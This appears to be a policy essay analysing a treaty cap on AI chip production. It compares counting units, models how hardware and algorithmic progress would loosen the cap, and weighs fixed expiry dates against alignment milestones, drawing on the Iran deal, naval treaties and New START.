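High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a promising thing to count because almost all of it goes into AI chips. The four large designers used about 90% of the world's supply by value in 2025, up from 66% in 2024, so a limit on HBM would hardly affect phones. It might even help phone makers by freeing wafer capacity for ordinary memory, because HBM takes up roughly three times as much capacity per bit, according to The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines*. But memory makers could switch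 that capacity back to HBM when the cap ended, although packaging would limit how quickly the extra memory became AI chips.

The cap would have to count gigabytes of HBM, since the price per gigabyte differs between generations. Outsiders can't yet count them well. Epoch AI infers the size of the market from company statements and analysts' estimates of market share, and trusts its annual totals more than its quarterly ones. Inspectors would need the manufacturers' production records.

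Memory has grown almost as fast as computing power in recent chips. Nvidia's H100 has 80 gigabytes of HBM, and its later B200 has 192, or 2.4 times as much. Dean puts the B200's performance at 2.5 times the H100's, so a memory cap would have loosened very little between these two generations. But a cap would give designers a new reason to economise on memory, so the ratio of computing power to memory might not stay so stable. A cap counted in gigabytes would also not account for faster memory.

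Advanced packaging is similarly specific to AI. In 2025, the same four designers used about 87% of the capacity of CoWoS, TSMC's main packaging method. TSMC processes packages on wafers too, and a bigger package takes up more of each wafer, so a cap on packaging wafers would restrain the 14-reticle designs that a cap on chips would miss. It would not restrain vertical stacking, which puts more silicon into the same area. TSMC plans to offer stacks of its A14 chips in 2029. TSMC doesn't publish its packaging capacity, and analysts' figures for the end of 2025 range from 65,000 to 75,000 wafers a month.

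### Yearly production and the stock of chips

All of these units measure production, but breakout time depends on the stock of working chips. If the world produces P H100-equivalents a year and each chip lasts L years, the stock grows to P × L and then levels off, because chips wear out as fast as new ones arrive.

Dean forecast that factories would make AI chips equivalent to 11 million H100s in 2025, bringing the world's total to 18 million. Assuming chips last five years, if a treaty fixed production at 11 million a year from January 2026, the stock would keep growing for five years and level off at 55 million, about three times its size when the cap began. To hold the stock at 18 million, the treaty would have to limit production to 3.6 million a year, about a third of the 2025 level.

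Companies often retire chips because better ones are available, so they would also keep chips longer if the cap limited replacements. If chips lasted eight years, production of 11 million a year would lead to a stock of 88 million.

Under a wafer cap the stock would never level off, because each year's chips would be better than the last. If computing per wafer grows by 35% a year, five years of production add up to about three times the latest year's output, since the older chips count for less:

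1 + 1/1.35 + 1/1.35² + 1/1.35³ + 1/1.35⁴ ≈ 3.0

After the first five years, the total would keep growing by 35% a year, still far slower than without a cap. Epoch AI estimates that the computing capacity of AI chips has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022.

A treaty must also specify when a chip counts as produced. Epoch AI assumes the logic wafer is finished about ten weeks before the final product ships, and packaging takes place about eight weeks before. In January 2026, Nvidia held unfinished goods valued at $8.8 billion at cost, across all its products, as well as stocks of memory and other materials. If a cap covered only finished chips, companies could stockpile logic dies and memory for years and assemble them as soon as the cap ended. The Iran deal allowed a similar overhang by letting Iran make centrifuges without rotors. If the treaty counted wafers as they left the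 fab, the dies would fall under the cap before anyone could store them.

### How much more computing a wafer yields each year

Let h be the yearly growth in computing power per wafer. Chip performance alone is a poor guide to h because a larger die makes a chip more powerful, but fewer of these chips fit on a wafer. Computing power per wafer therefore rises less than computing power per chip.

Dean corrects for this. He forecast that Nvidia's Rubin chip would have six times the performance of the H100, released three years earlier, with about 2.4 times the silicon. Dividing 6 by 2.4 gives a 2.5-fold gain per unit of silicon in three years, or h = 1.35. He found that this matched a historical trend from Epoch AI. The current version of that trend has 16-bit performance growing by 36% a year, but that figure is per chip and isn't corrected for die size, so the close match is less reassuring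 than it seems.

TSMC's own figures suggest a slower rate. The table combines figures from AnandTech's *TSMC's Roadmap at a Glance* and Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029* (2026). Density is the number of transistors in a given area, and the speed gains are at the same power.

| New process | Compared with | Density | Speed | Volume production |
|---|---|---|---|---|
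| N3E | N5 | 1.3 times | +18% | Late 2023 |
| N2 | N3E | 1.15 times | +10 to 15% | Late 2025 |
| A16 | N2P (a faster N2) | 1.07 to 1.10 times | +8 to 10% | 2027 |
| A14 | N2 | 1.2 times | +10 to 15% | 2028 |

From N3E to A14, density rises by a factor of 1.38 (1.15 × 1.2) and speed by a factor of 1.21 to 1.32. Multiplying the two gives 1.7 to 1.8 times the computing per wafer in about four and a half years, or 12 to 14% growth a year. Even this estimate may be too high, because faster, more densely packed transistors can produce more heat than the chip can shed.

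The gap between 1.13 and 1.35 has to come mainly from better chip design, such as circuits specialised for AI arithmetic. Some of it may reflect optimism, since Dean attributed a 1.7-fold gain to the step from TSMC's N4 process to N3, whereas the first row of the table multiplies out to about 1.5, and N4 is itself a version of N5. The best available estimate for h is 1.35, but 1.13 is plausible if designers run out of improvements.

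Neither rate would be steady. TSMC now plans a new process for AI chips every two years, and has delayed A16 from 2026 to 2027. Epoch AI found that the performance a dollar buys grew by only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as a new generation of Nvidia chips took over. A wafer cap would probably loosen in similar jumps. The cap might also change h. Chipmakers with limited sales would have less money for new processes but a stronger reason to get more out of every wafer.

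The same data give rough rates for the other units:

| Unit | Yearly growth in computing per unit | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Wafers for AI chips | 1.13 to 1.35 times | TSMC's processes; Dean's forecast |
| Chips | 1.36 to 1.8 times | Epoch AI's 16-bit trend; P100 to GB300 |
| H100-equivalents | None, in peak performance | Definition of the unit |
| Gigabytes of HBM | About 1.14 times | Long-run growth in performance, divided by growth in memory |

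The memory rate is based on the older trends in *Machine Learning Trends*, in which performance doubled every 2.3 years and memory capacity doubled every four years. Over a decade, a cap on chips would loosen by a factor of 22 at the table's lower rate, and a cap on memory would loosen by a factor of less than four.

### How quickly algorithms improve

Let a be the factor by which algorithmic efficiency grows each year. If a is 3, training a model of a given ability takes a third as much computation as it did the year before. Nobody can observe this factor directly, so researchers estimate how much computation an older method would have needed to match a newer one, and their estimates differ enormously.

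Barnett's *The Closing Window* gives a range of 3 to 60 times a year for algorithmic progress. The low end comes from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues of past progress in language models. Epoch AI's estimate from December 2025 is about 6, with a range of 1 to 50, and MIRI's estimate from the same month is 16 to 60. Epoch AI's range starts at 1, which would mean no progress, so it covers nearly every view a negotiator might hold.

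Prices offer a partial check on estimates of *a*. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. The decline reflects better algorithms, better hardware and economic forces such as competition. Epoch AI estimates that hardware performance per dollar improves 49% a year. Dividing that out leaves a factor of 3.4 to 6.7 a year for everything else, which fits the lower estimates better than MIRI's. But these are prices for running models, and a company can cut them without finding a cheaper way to train.

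The yearly average also doesn't show large single advances. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind current language models, cut the computation required by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. They worry that another such advance could undermine an agreement with little warning, whereas steady progress would give governments time to notice that the limits were failing.

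### The loosening formula

Suppose a treaty allows W wafers of AI chips a year and never changes that number. After t years, the effective compute added each year is:

W × (h × a)^t

W is the computing power that this number of wafers yields in the first year. Effective compute measures each chip by what it could do with that year's algorithms. The table shows growth over eight, ten and fifteen years, the lengths of the main limits in the Iran deal.

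| Cap and assumptions | Doubling time | 8 years | 10 years | 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wafers; algorithms frozen; h = 1.13 | 5.7 years | 2.7 times | 3.4 times | 6.3 times |
| Wafers; algorithms frozen; h = 1.3 | 2.6 years | 8 times | 14 times | 51 times |
| Wafers; algorithms frozen; h = 1.35 | 2.3 years | 11 times | 20 times | 90 times |
| H100-equivalents; a = 3 | 7.6 months | 6,600 times | 59,000 times | 14 million times |
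| Wafers; a = 3; h = 1.3 | 6 months | 54,000 times | 810,000 times | 730 million times |
| Wafers; a = 3; h = 1.35 | 6 months | 72,000 times | 1.2 million times | 1.3 billion times |
| Wafers; a = 6; h = 1.35 | 4 months | 19 million times | 1.2 billion times | 42 trillion times |

These figures take rates from a few years of rapidly growing investment and extend them for a decade or more, so they are not forecasts. Nobody knows whether algorithms can become 14 million times more efficient, since any task must need some minimum amount of computation. The figures for the early years are more informative because they require less extrapolation. With a = 3 and h = 1.35, a wafer cap would loosen 16-fold in two years.

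The choice of unit matters a great deal if algorithms stand still. Over fifteen years, a wafer cap would let the computing power produced each year grow 90-fold at Dean's rate, while a cap in H100-equivalents would hold it constant. If algorithms improve threefold a year, counting H100-equivalents instead of wafers only lengthens the doubling time of yearly production, adjusted for better algorithms, from about six months to under eight. Negotiators could therefore gain very little from agreeing on the better unit unless they also dealt with algorithms.

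To keep yearly additions of effective compute constant, a treaty would have to shrink the wafer allowance by a factor of h × a each year. If algorithms stopped improving and h were 1.35, the cut would be 26% a year, which chipmakers might be able to plan for. If algorithms also improved threefold each year, the cut would be 75% a year, and after three years the allowance would be about 1.5% of its original size.

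Even stopping chip production altogether would end only the gains from better hardware, because better algorithms usually work on chips that already exist. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year (a = 3), a fixed stock of 18 million H100s would be equivalent to 162 million after two years, measured at the starting level of efficiency.

The same progress makes violations easier to hide. MIRI's draft sets the monitoring threshold at 16 H100s. At a threefold improvement each year, a single H100 could do the same training about two and a half years later. Scher and colleagues conclude that the threshold would have to fall at the same rate. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites reliably detect computing facilities above 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 H100s, and might miss smaller ones. A secret project that needs 100,000 H100s today would need only 10,000 in about two years. Barnett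 thinks that controls on computing power would probably become unworkable if one consumer graphics chip were enough to train a dangerous model.

### Whether a cap would slow algorithmic progress

The formula treats a as independent of the cap, which may be wrong. Researchers test new algorithms by training models, so a shortage of chips could slow their work. In a scenario where AI systems do much of the research, Dean expected a leading AI company to devote about 35% of its computing power to research experiments by the end of 2027.

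The most direct evidence comes from *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025). Barnett listed 36 improvements in pretraining, the main stage of training, that the developers of the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 had used. For each, he estimated how much computation its inventors needed and how powerful their hardware was. By his estimates, researchers could still have developed half of them with no more than eight H100s, or with no more total computation than OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019.

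A fab cap would be much looser than either limit. Companies would keep all their existing chips, and under most designs they would still receive new ones. If researchers with eight H100s could have made half of these improvements, a limit on new production seems unlikely to prevent many such improvements in its first years.

A cap could still have a larger effect later. Among the innovations in the study that took significant resources, the computation required doubled every year. Under a wafer cap, the stock of computing power would eventually grow by only about 35% a year, so the most demanding research would run short. But the doubling happened while computing power was becoming abundant, and researchers may have used more of it just because it was available. The count of innovations also doesn't measure how much each one contributed. If the half that needed large experiments produced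 most of the gain in efficiency, a cap would slow progress more than the study's main result suggests.

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) separates algorithmic advances that depend on large amounts of computing power from those that also help smaller models. It argues that the second kind would continue under even the strictest hardware controls, and cites DeepSeek-V3, a near-frontier model that its Chinese developers built under some hardware constraints. DeepSeek-V3 is weaker evidence that such advances would continue under a worldwide cap. Its developers could learn from the published work of American companies that had far more chips, but a worldwide cap would leave every company short of chips.

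AI systems could also raise *a*. Scher and colleagues warn that a system able to automate much of AI research could find more efficient algorithms fast enough to offset hardware limits. Such a system would run on existing chips, so a production cap agreed after it was developed would come too late to prevent that progress.

A fab cap would probably slow algorithmic progress somewhat, and by less in its early years than later. The available studies are too limited to estimate the size of the reduction. They don't support setting a to 1, as the frozen rows of the table do, unless governments also restrict research.

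Scher and colleagues' draft agreement would ban research that makes general AI models more capable, and inspectors would check that permitted training used only approved methods. They think enforcement is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. It would still be much harder than counting wafers, because fabs are few and enormous, while a researcher can develop an idea privately and wait to use it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) names algorithmic progress as one of the core difficulties in checking compliance with any such agreement.

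A research ban would also need its own duration clause. If the ban ended five years before the production cap, and algorithmic efficiency then improved threefold each year, algorithms alone would increase the effective compute available under the cap 243-fold before the cap expired. Much of that increase could come in the first few months, because researchers might return with ideas they had worked out during the ban.

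## Setting a fixed expiry date

The simplest duration clause for a cap on chip fabrication is a date. Suppose a treaty limits AI chip production from 1 January 2027, and the limit lapses on 1 January 2037 unless every party agrees to extend it. Governments and chipmakers then know what they have accepted, how long it will last, and exactly when to be ready for it to end.

### Why governments prefer agreements that end

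Most international agreements have a fixed term. In *The Continent of International Law*, Koremenos (2020) examined a random sample from the UN's register of treaties and found that over 80% of economic agreements and just over half of environmental ones were due to end on a set date.

Barbara Koremenos, a political scientist at the University of Michigan, attributes this to what she calls uncertainty about the state of the world. After governments sign an agreement, events that nobody could foresee or control may change who gains from it. A government that fears being stuck with bad terms may refuse to sign at all, and a fixed term protects it from that. In *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (2005), she tested the idea statistically and found that governments used fixed terms more often when uncertainty was high and when they were more averse to risk, and less often when such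 terms were burdensome.

*Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment* (Koremenos 2019) reports that high uncertainty affected 60% of the 234 agreements in its sample. In an earlier count of 145 agreements, *The Continent of International Law* (Koremenos 2009) put the share at 68% for security agreements and 80% for economic ones. A fab cap would be both a security and an economic agreement, and it would concern a technology whose value and dangers are unusually hard to predict.

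Koremenos illustrates the theory with the International Coffee Agreement of 1962, under which exporting countries accepted quotas to raise and steady the price, and importing countries enforced them. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large shares, while many African producers were growing quickly and wanted shares that could change. They could not have agreed on permanent quotas, but they could all accept the 1962 shares for a few years. Governments changed the quotas in 1968, 1976 and 1983, and by 1983 Brazil's share had fallen from 39.2% to 30.8%. Koremenos thinks the United States would probably have refused to join an agreement with no end date, because it wanted to support Latin American economies during the Cold War and had no lasting interest in a coffee cartel.

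A cap on AI chip fabrication would start a similar argument. Taiwan makes almost all advanced AI chips, while the United States and China both want to make more of their own. Neither is likely to accept a permanent division of production based on today's output, but they might accept one for five or ten years.

Fixed terms may also speed up the talks. *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* (2014) found that negotiators took twice as long over agreements without a fixed term as over short-term ones. Some of that difference may arise because governments choose short terms for matters that are easy to settle anyway. But even modestly reducing the delay would be valuable, because the world's AI computing capacity has been more than tripling each year. After an extra year of talks, the cap would start from a much larger stock of chips.

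This research explains what governments are willing to sign, but it is weaker evidence about how well an agreement protects anyone after it ends. Growers and drinkers can recover if a coffee agreement lapses too soon, whereas supporters of a fab cap fear a disaster that nobody could reverse. Koremenos compares a successful finite agreement to treatment for a broken limb, which stops when the limb has healed. But doctors check the limb before they stop treatment, whereas a treaty with a fixed ten-year term would end whether or not the danger had passed.

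### Choosing the date

If AI turns out to be less dangerous than governments feared, or if the cap achieves nothing, a fixed expiry date limits the loss of cheaper computing to ten years. To extend the cap, supporters have to argue for it again, using evidence that didn't exist when they first proposed it. If the cap were permanent, its opponents would have to make the case for change.

A fixed date does nothing to limit the harm from the opposite mistake, which is ending the cap while the danger remains. To avoid ending it too early, the drafter has to guess when AI will become dangerous and when researchers will know how to make it safe. Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, gives 2038 as his median date for AI that could take over the world or at least double the pace of science. But his 80% range runs from about three years to more than a century, according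 to *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026). Scher and colleagues cite median forecasts of 2028 to 2033 for AI that can automate AI research, and think a halt might have to last for decades.

A cap from 2027 to 2037 would cover the second set of forecasts and end a year before Ord's median. If the cap worked, it would delay the dangerous systems, possibly until after it expired. According to Koremenos's theory, uncertainty makes governments want an end date, but with AI it also makes a good date very hard to choose.

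Proposed durations vary widely. The Future of Life Institute's March 2023 open letter asked AI companies to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. *A Narrow Path*, which Andrea Miotti and colleagues published in 2024, calls for measures that would prevent anyone from developing superintelligence for 20 years. That figure is a target for how long the measures should hold, and unlike a sunset clause, it would not require governments to lift anything in year 20. Ord similarly distinguishes a pause, after which development resumes automatically, from a moratorium, which lasts until society decides there is a compelling case for ending it. He prefers a moratorium.

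### Preparing for the last day

The main weakness of a fixed date is that companies can prepare for it. TSMC started building its first Arizona fab in April 2021 and reached volume production in the last quarter of 2024, about three and a half years later. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology found that fabs built worldwide between 1990 and 2020 took a little under two years on average, so three years is a reasonable assumption for a modern plant. To be ready on 1 January 2037, companies would have to break ground around January 2034, at the end of the cap's seventh year.

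If the treaty limits only output, companies are allowed to build new plants while the cap is in force. Suppose the cap is 10 million H100-equivalents a year, and companies build enough new plants to produce 40 million. World production could quadruple when the cap expires in January 2037, without anyone having broken the treaty.

Negotiators could also ban the construction of new AI chip fabs until the cap expires. The first new fabs would then open around January 2040, so a ten-year ban would hold back new capacity for about thirteen years. Governments that wanted new fabs to be ready when the cap ended would object, and they might settle for letting construction resume in year nine.

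If the treaty banned only construction, companies could still order lithography machines and train engineers during the cap, so that only the buildings were missing when the cap ended. If it banned new equipment but allowed construction, they could put up empty buildings and install the machines later. Either kind of preparation would shorten the three-year wait.

Phone chips create a larger gap. In 2025 AI chips used about a tenth of TSMC's most advanced capacity, so a company could open a fab for phone chips in year nine and switch it to AI chips in year eleven. To prevent this, the treaty would have to restrict every advanced logic fab, which few governments would accept. Restricting new plants for high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging would be easier. AI chips use most of the output of both, so companies would have few innocent reasons to expand them under a cap.

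Inspectors would have several years to notice preparations. The dates in this table are illustrative and assume a three-year construction period.

| Preparation | Likely dates | What inspectors would see |
|---|---|---|
| Fab buildings | From January 2034 | Cleared sites, cleanrooms, new power and water connections |
| Lithography machines | Orders in 2034 and 2035 | More orders at ASML than the permitted output requires |
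| Memory and packaging lines | 2035 and 2036 | Floor space and tools that the cap leaves no use for |
| Engineers | 2035 and 2036 | Heavy recruitment, and transfers from working fabs |
| New chip designs | 2036 | Trial wafers for products that nobody is selling yet |
| Unfinished chips | 2036 | Stocks of logic dies and memory growing faster than sales |

The lithography orders would be the most useful sign, because one company makes all the EUV machines. Training would be the hardest to restrict, since the same engineers can run a fab for phone chips. Unless the treaty prohibited these preparations, inspectors could only warn governments how large the increase in 2037 was likely to be.

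#### The ten-year limit in the CHIPS Act

American law already has a time-limited restriction on building fabs. Under the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, a company that takes federal money for chip plants in the United States must agree not to make a "material expansion" of its chip manufacturing in China for ten years after the award. The same limit covers a few other countries, including Russia and Iran.

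In a rule of September 2023, the Commerce Department defined "material expansion" as building a new plant or increasing an existing plant's capacity by more than 5% through added cleanrooms, production lines or other space. The rule is looser for older chips, which the Act calls "legacy" semiconductors. Companies may enlarge existing legacy plants by up to 10%, and may build new ones if at least 85% of the output, by value, goes into products used in the host country.

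This limit applies to construction, which a cap on output would not cover. Commerce made its awards to TSMC, Samsung and Micron in late 2024, so their limits end in late 2034. If one of them then started building an advanced fab in China, the fab would probably not open until 2037. But the rule defines expansion as added space, so a company can still raise output by putting better machines into its existing rooms.

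The limit also loosens as technology advances. For logic chips, the Act initially counted the 28-nanometre generation and older as legacy. Every two years, the Commerce Secretary must consider whether to add newer technology to the definition. The Act provides only for additions, so a plant that is off limits in year two may be allowed in year eight. This makes sense for a law meant to protect an American lead, because older processes matter less to that lead. In a fab cap, a similar rule would lift the limit on chips that were still as useful for AI as when the cap began.

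#### The battleship holiday

In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy limited the total tonnage of their battleships and, with a few exceptions, agreed not to start new ones for about ten years. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 extended this "building holiday" to the end of 1936. In December 1934 Japan gave the required two years' notice that it was leaving the Washington treaty, and its withdrawal ended the treaty for all five powers.

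Britain ordered two battleships, *King George V* and *Prince of Wales*, in the summer of 1936 and laid their keels on 1 January 1937, the first day after the ban on building new battleships ended. Japan began designing the *Yamato*, a ship of nearly twice the 35,000 tons that the treaty allowed, in 1934 and laid its keel in November 1937.

The holiday stopped navies from laying keels, but they could still design ships and place orders, and they took full advantage of this. Even so, the holiday continued to delay new battleships after it ended, as *King George V* did not enter service until late 1940. A ban on fab construction would also continue to delay new fabs after it ended. The rush of 1937 is only moderate evidence about end dates in general, because Japan was about to invade China and Germany was rearming. Britain would have wanted new battleships in those years even if no treaty had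 been expiring.

### Ending the cap in steps

The treaty could raise the cap gradually instead of removing it in one day. In the example above, suppose the cap rises by 41% a year from January 2037 and reaches 40 million H100-equivalents in 2040. If chips last five years, the world has 50 million H100-equivalents when the cap starts to rise. The table compares this schedule with removing the cap in one day, with all figures in millions of H100-equivalents.

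| Year | Production, cap ends at once | Stock at year's end | Production, cap ends in steps | Stock at year's end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2037 | 40 | 80 | 14 | 54 |
| 2038 | 40 | 110 | 20 | 64 |
| 2039 | 40 | 140 | 28 | 82 |
| 2040 | 40 | 170 | 40 | 112 |
| 2041 | 40 | 200 | 40 | 142 |

If the cap ends at once, the stock of computing power grows by 60% in the first year. If it ends in steps, the stock grows by 8% in the first year and never by more than about 36% in any year. The stock levels off at 200 million in both cases, in 2041 if the cap ends at once and in 2044 if it ends in steps.

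The steps would also weaken the incentive to build fabs early, because a fab that opened in January 2037 would be allowed to produce little extra for the first year or two. Iran's enrichment plan was similarly meant to spread its expansion over years 11 to 13.

Rodriguez and Cox describe a faster version in a scenario called Plan A, where governments use tradable permits for computing power to hold growth to one doubling a year. At that rate, the limit in the example would rise from 10 million to 40 million in two years. Permits would let companies with the most valuable uses buy a larger share, and in the scenario the proceeds fund a dividend to citizens.

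Nora Belrose, an AI researcher who opposes a pause, doubted that governments would manage anything so orderly. In *AI pause will likely backfire*, a 2023 essay, she predicted that the timing would become a culture-war issue with little connection to safety research, and that members of the agreement would be forced to hurry as countries outside it caught up. Writing the steps into the treaty at the start would help with the first problem, because governments would not need to decide again each year, but it would not relieve the pressure from countries outside the agreement.

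### Whether a restriction stores up a leap

Belrose's larger objection was that a pause would create an overhang. She assumed that a realistic pause would stop companies from training more powerful models but leave chip research alone, because graphics chips have many other uses. The computing power that a dollar buys doubled every two and a half years between 2006 and 2021. If that continued, a dollar would buy 16 times as much computing power after ten years and 256 times as much after twenty. At the 49% a year that Epoch AI now estimates, it would buy 54 times as much after ten years.

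When the pause ended, developers could use all of this at once, which Belrose thought would be more dangerous than steady progress. Researchers make AI systems safer by watching how they behave, correcting faults and trying again, and a sudden jump would leave little time to learn from one generation before the next arrived. She thought lifting the pause gradually would not fully solve this, because the hardware developers could legally use would still improve faster than it would have without a pause.

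#### Looking for precedents

In *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (December 2023), the research group AI Impacts searched several hundred graphs of technical progress for the same pattern, in which something external stopped progress, the inputs kept improving, and a burst of catching up followed.

It found one partial case. The land speed record hardly moved between 1939 and 1963, because the war diverted industry and jet engines at first went only to military aircraft. Once private buyers could get jet engines, drivers broke the record repeatedly within two years, though it never quite returned to its pre-war trend. Optical cables and particle accelerators also stalled and then improved suddenly, but technical difficulties had caused those delays, so these cases don't show what happens when a ban ends.

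AI Impacts suggested several reasons why overhangs are rare. One is that a ban reduces demand for the inputs. Racing cars are a negligible part of the market for jet engines, so the engines improved regardless of demand from racing. But AI developers are among the main buyers of advanced chips, and if they bought fewer, chipmakers would have less reason to improve the chips. A ban also scares off investors and talented people, who may be slow to return.

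The search found almost no overhangs, but this is weak evidence about how common they are after bans, because very few of those technologies had ever been under a ban that later ended completely. AI Impacts considered one obvious case, Prohibition in the United States, but could not find comparable data on the cost of making alcohol before and after.

Readers on the LessWrong forum raised the naval treaties as a counterexample in a thread called *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies*. One pointed out that the American aircraft carrier fleet grew about eightfold during the Second World War, using aircraft that had improved throughout the treaty years. Another replied that the United States would have built many ships in any war with Japan. The study's author then checked figures for total naval tonnage, which seemed to show an overhang for the US navy and perhaps the Italian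 one, but not for the other great powers. He concluded that the data were too unreliable to use.

#### How a production cap changes the argument

Belrose was describing a pause in training, during which companies could go on buying chips, either for uses that remained legal or to prepare for the pause's end. A fab cap limits chip production itself, so far fewer chips can accumulate. Dean estimates the world's stock at 18 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Two years of growth at the recent rate would raise that to about 196 million, while two years under a treaty that fixed production at 11 million a year would raise it to about 40 million.

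Recent evidence suggests that such a cap would restrain the build-up. In 2024 and 2025, the most common obstacle to adding AI computing power was the supply of electricity for data centres. A cap on fabs would have had less effect then, because finished chips were waiting for power. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, reports that chip production is now becoming the tightest limit.

Three things can still build up under a production cap. Developers may keep improving algorithms on existing chips throughout the cap, and could apply those improvements to any new chips they receive. Companies can build fabs before the cap ends unless the treaty forbids it. Engineers can also develop better manufacturing processes and chip designs, though the cap prevents them from using these in full.

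The third of these depends on what the cap counts. If it counts wafers, each better chip design goes into production as soon as it is ready, so the cap loosens every year and little growth is held back for the end. If it counts H100-equivalents, fabs need fewer wafers each year to make the permitted computing power. At the growth rates estimated earlier, the computing power from each wafer would rise between 3.4-fold and 20-fold in ten years. Existing fabs could therefore multiply their output of AI computing power when the cap ended, without new buildings, as long as memory and packaging kept up. Counting H100-equivalents thus holds the limit steadier during the cap but produces a larger jump afterwards, which is a good reason to combine it with a gradual release.

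Ord also worries that computing power could accumulate during a moratorium, or that developers could advance to just below the permitted level and race ahead once the moratorium ended. He suggests extending the restrictions to the few companies that make essential chipmaking equipment. That would reduce the jump in capacity from new fabs and from fabs switched from phone chips, but not from better algorithms. It would also be costly for every industry that uses advanced chips.

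### Whether the date would hold

Some of these problems would disappear if governments usually extended temporary restrictions. AI Impacts thinks they do, because the coalition that won the ban still exists when the end date approaches, the restriction has become normal, and the industry that opposed it may be poorer and less influential. Governments also tend to keep some rules when they lift a ban. In 1974 American scientists stopped certain experiments with recombinant DNA, and a conference at Asilomar the next year replaced the moratorium with strict guidelines. The rules have loosened since, but they remain stricter than before the moratorium.

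This argument fits national law better than treaties. A legislature can extend a national ban by majority vote, but extending a treaty usually requires the consent of each government it binds. The chip industry might also stay powerful under a fab cap, since it would still sell chips for phones, cars and computers. Companies that had already built fabs for 2037 would stand to lose billions of dollars if the cap were extended.

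New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, shows how an extension can run out. It took effect in February 2011 for ten years and allowed one extension of up to five. The two governments agreed to the full five years in 2021, two days before the treaty would have lapsed. On-site inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 but said it would keep to the numerical limits. In September 2025 Vladimir Putin offered to keep to them for a year after the treaty ended if the United States did the same.

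The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 with no binding replacement. Donald Trump called for a new and better treaty instead of an extension, and Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said that Russia would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did. Governments may therefore keep to limits after they expire, but either one can exceed them without breaking any obligation, and the other has no inspectors to detect it.

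Both countries could also exceed the old limit of 1,550 deployed warheads without making new warheads. New START did not limit warheads in storage, and many American and Russian missiles can carry more warheads than they did under the treaty. A fab cap that counted only finished chips would leave a similar reserve of stored dies and memory.

How much companies build before the expiry date depends partly on whether they expect governments to extend the cap. An advanced fab costs tens of billions of dollars, and few investors would fund one that might stand idle because of an extension. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that uncertain returns already discourage very large investments in computing power, and cites the disbelief that met Sam Altman's attempt in early 2024 to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure. If everyone expected the cap to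 continue, companies would have even less reason to build early, but governments would be less willing to sign because they could no longer count on getting out after ten years.

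## Tying the end of the cap to alignment milestones

A treaty could keep the cap until someone reaches an alignment milestone, a specific, checkable result in making AI systems do what people intend, instead of ending it on a set date. This would give chipmakers and AI companies a reason to pay for safety research, because the cap would not expire on its own. It would be hard to choose a measurable result and a judge that rival governments will believe.

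### The milestone in the Iran deal

The Iran deal contained one milestone of this kind. The second round of sanctions relief, on Transition Day, was due after eight years or when the IAEA reached its Broader Conclusion, whichever came first.

The Broader Conclusion covers all of a state's nuclear material. Before the 1991 Gulf War, the IAEA vouched only for the material a state had declared. After the war, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a large secret weapons programme, and the agency began to look for undeclared material as well, as Hibbs explains in *Iran and the Evolution of Safeguards* (2015).

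To qualify for the IAEA's Broader Conclusion, a state must accept the Additional Protocol and its wider inspections. IAEA analysts then study the state's whole nuclear programme. They compare its declarations with inspection results, environmental samples, satellite images, trade data and information from other governments, and consider every plausible way the state could obtain a bomb. If they find no sign of diverted material, misused facilities or undeclared activity, the agency draws the Broader Conclusion and can inspect the state less often. It repeats the evaluation every year.

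Many states wait a long time for the Broader Conclusion. At the end of 2024, 137 states had both the Additional Protocol and a full inspection agreement in force, according to the IAEA. The agency had reached the Broader Conclusion for 75 of them, including Morocco for the first time, but for 61 others it could vouch only for declared material. The number of states with the Broader Conclusion was 67 in June 2019 and 74 at the end of 2022, according to an earlier edition and Hiroshima for Peace's *IAEA Safeguards Applied to the NPT NNWS* (2024). The net gain from June 2019 to the end of 2024 was therefore eight states in five and a half years. At that pace, the other 61 would need about four decades to get it, though this is only a rough guide because states differ greatly in how much they have to declare.

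Forecasts for Iran varied widely. Hibbs cites a former IAEA safeguards director who said in 2010 that the agency could reach the conclusion in about three years if Iran cooperated fully. Just before the 2015 deal, a former director expected it to take "many years" and thought an agreement of up to 20 years was reasonable.

Iran applied the Additional Protocol for only five years, from January 2016 to February 2021. In July 2022 the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, said the agency had "very limited visibility" of Iran's nuclear programme, The Iran Primer reports. Fifteen months later, the UN's missile restrictions still lapsed on schedule. The Wisconsin Project's *Iran Nuclear Deal Takes Effect* had said at the start of the deal that the second round of sanctions relief "will come in October 2023", treating the date as the real trigger.

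The wording made this almost inevitable. "Whichever is earlier" ends the restriction as soon as the treaty's date arrives or someone meets the milestone, while "whichever is later" keeps it in place until both have happened. The table applies both rules to a chip cap with a date of 2037.

| Milestone met in | "Whichever is earlier" | "Whichever is later" | Milestone alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2033 | 2033 | 2037 | 2033 |
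| 2042 | 2037 | 2042 | 2042 |
| Never | 2037 | Never | Never |

The "whichever is earlier" rule suited Iran. *Broader Conclusion that all nuclear material remains in peaceful activities* (2025), a blog post on the history of the term, infers that Iran asked for it. Hibbs reports that Iran refused a proposal from others to make the final lifting of sanctions depend on the Broader Conclusion.

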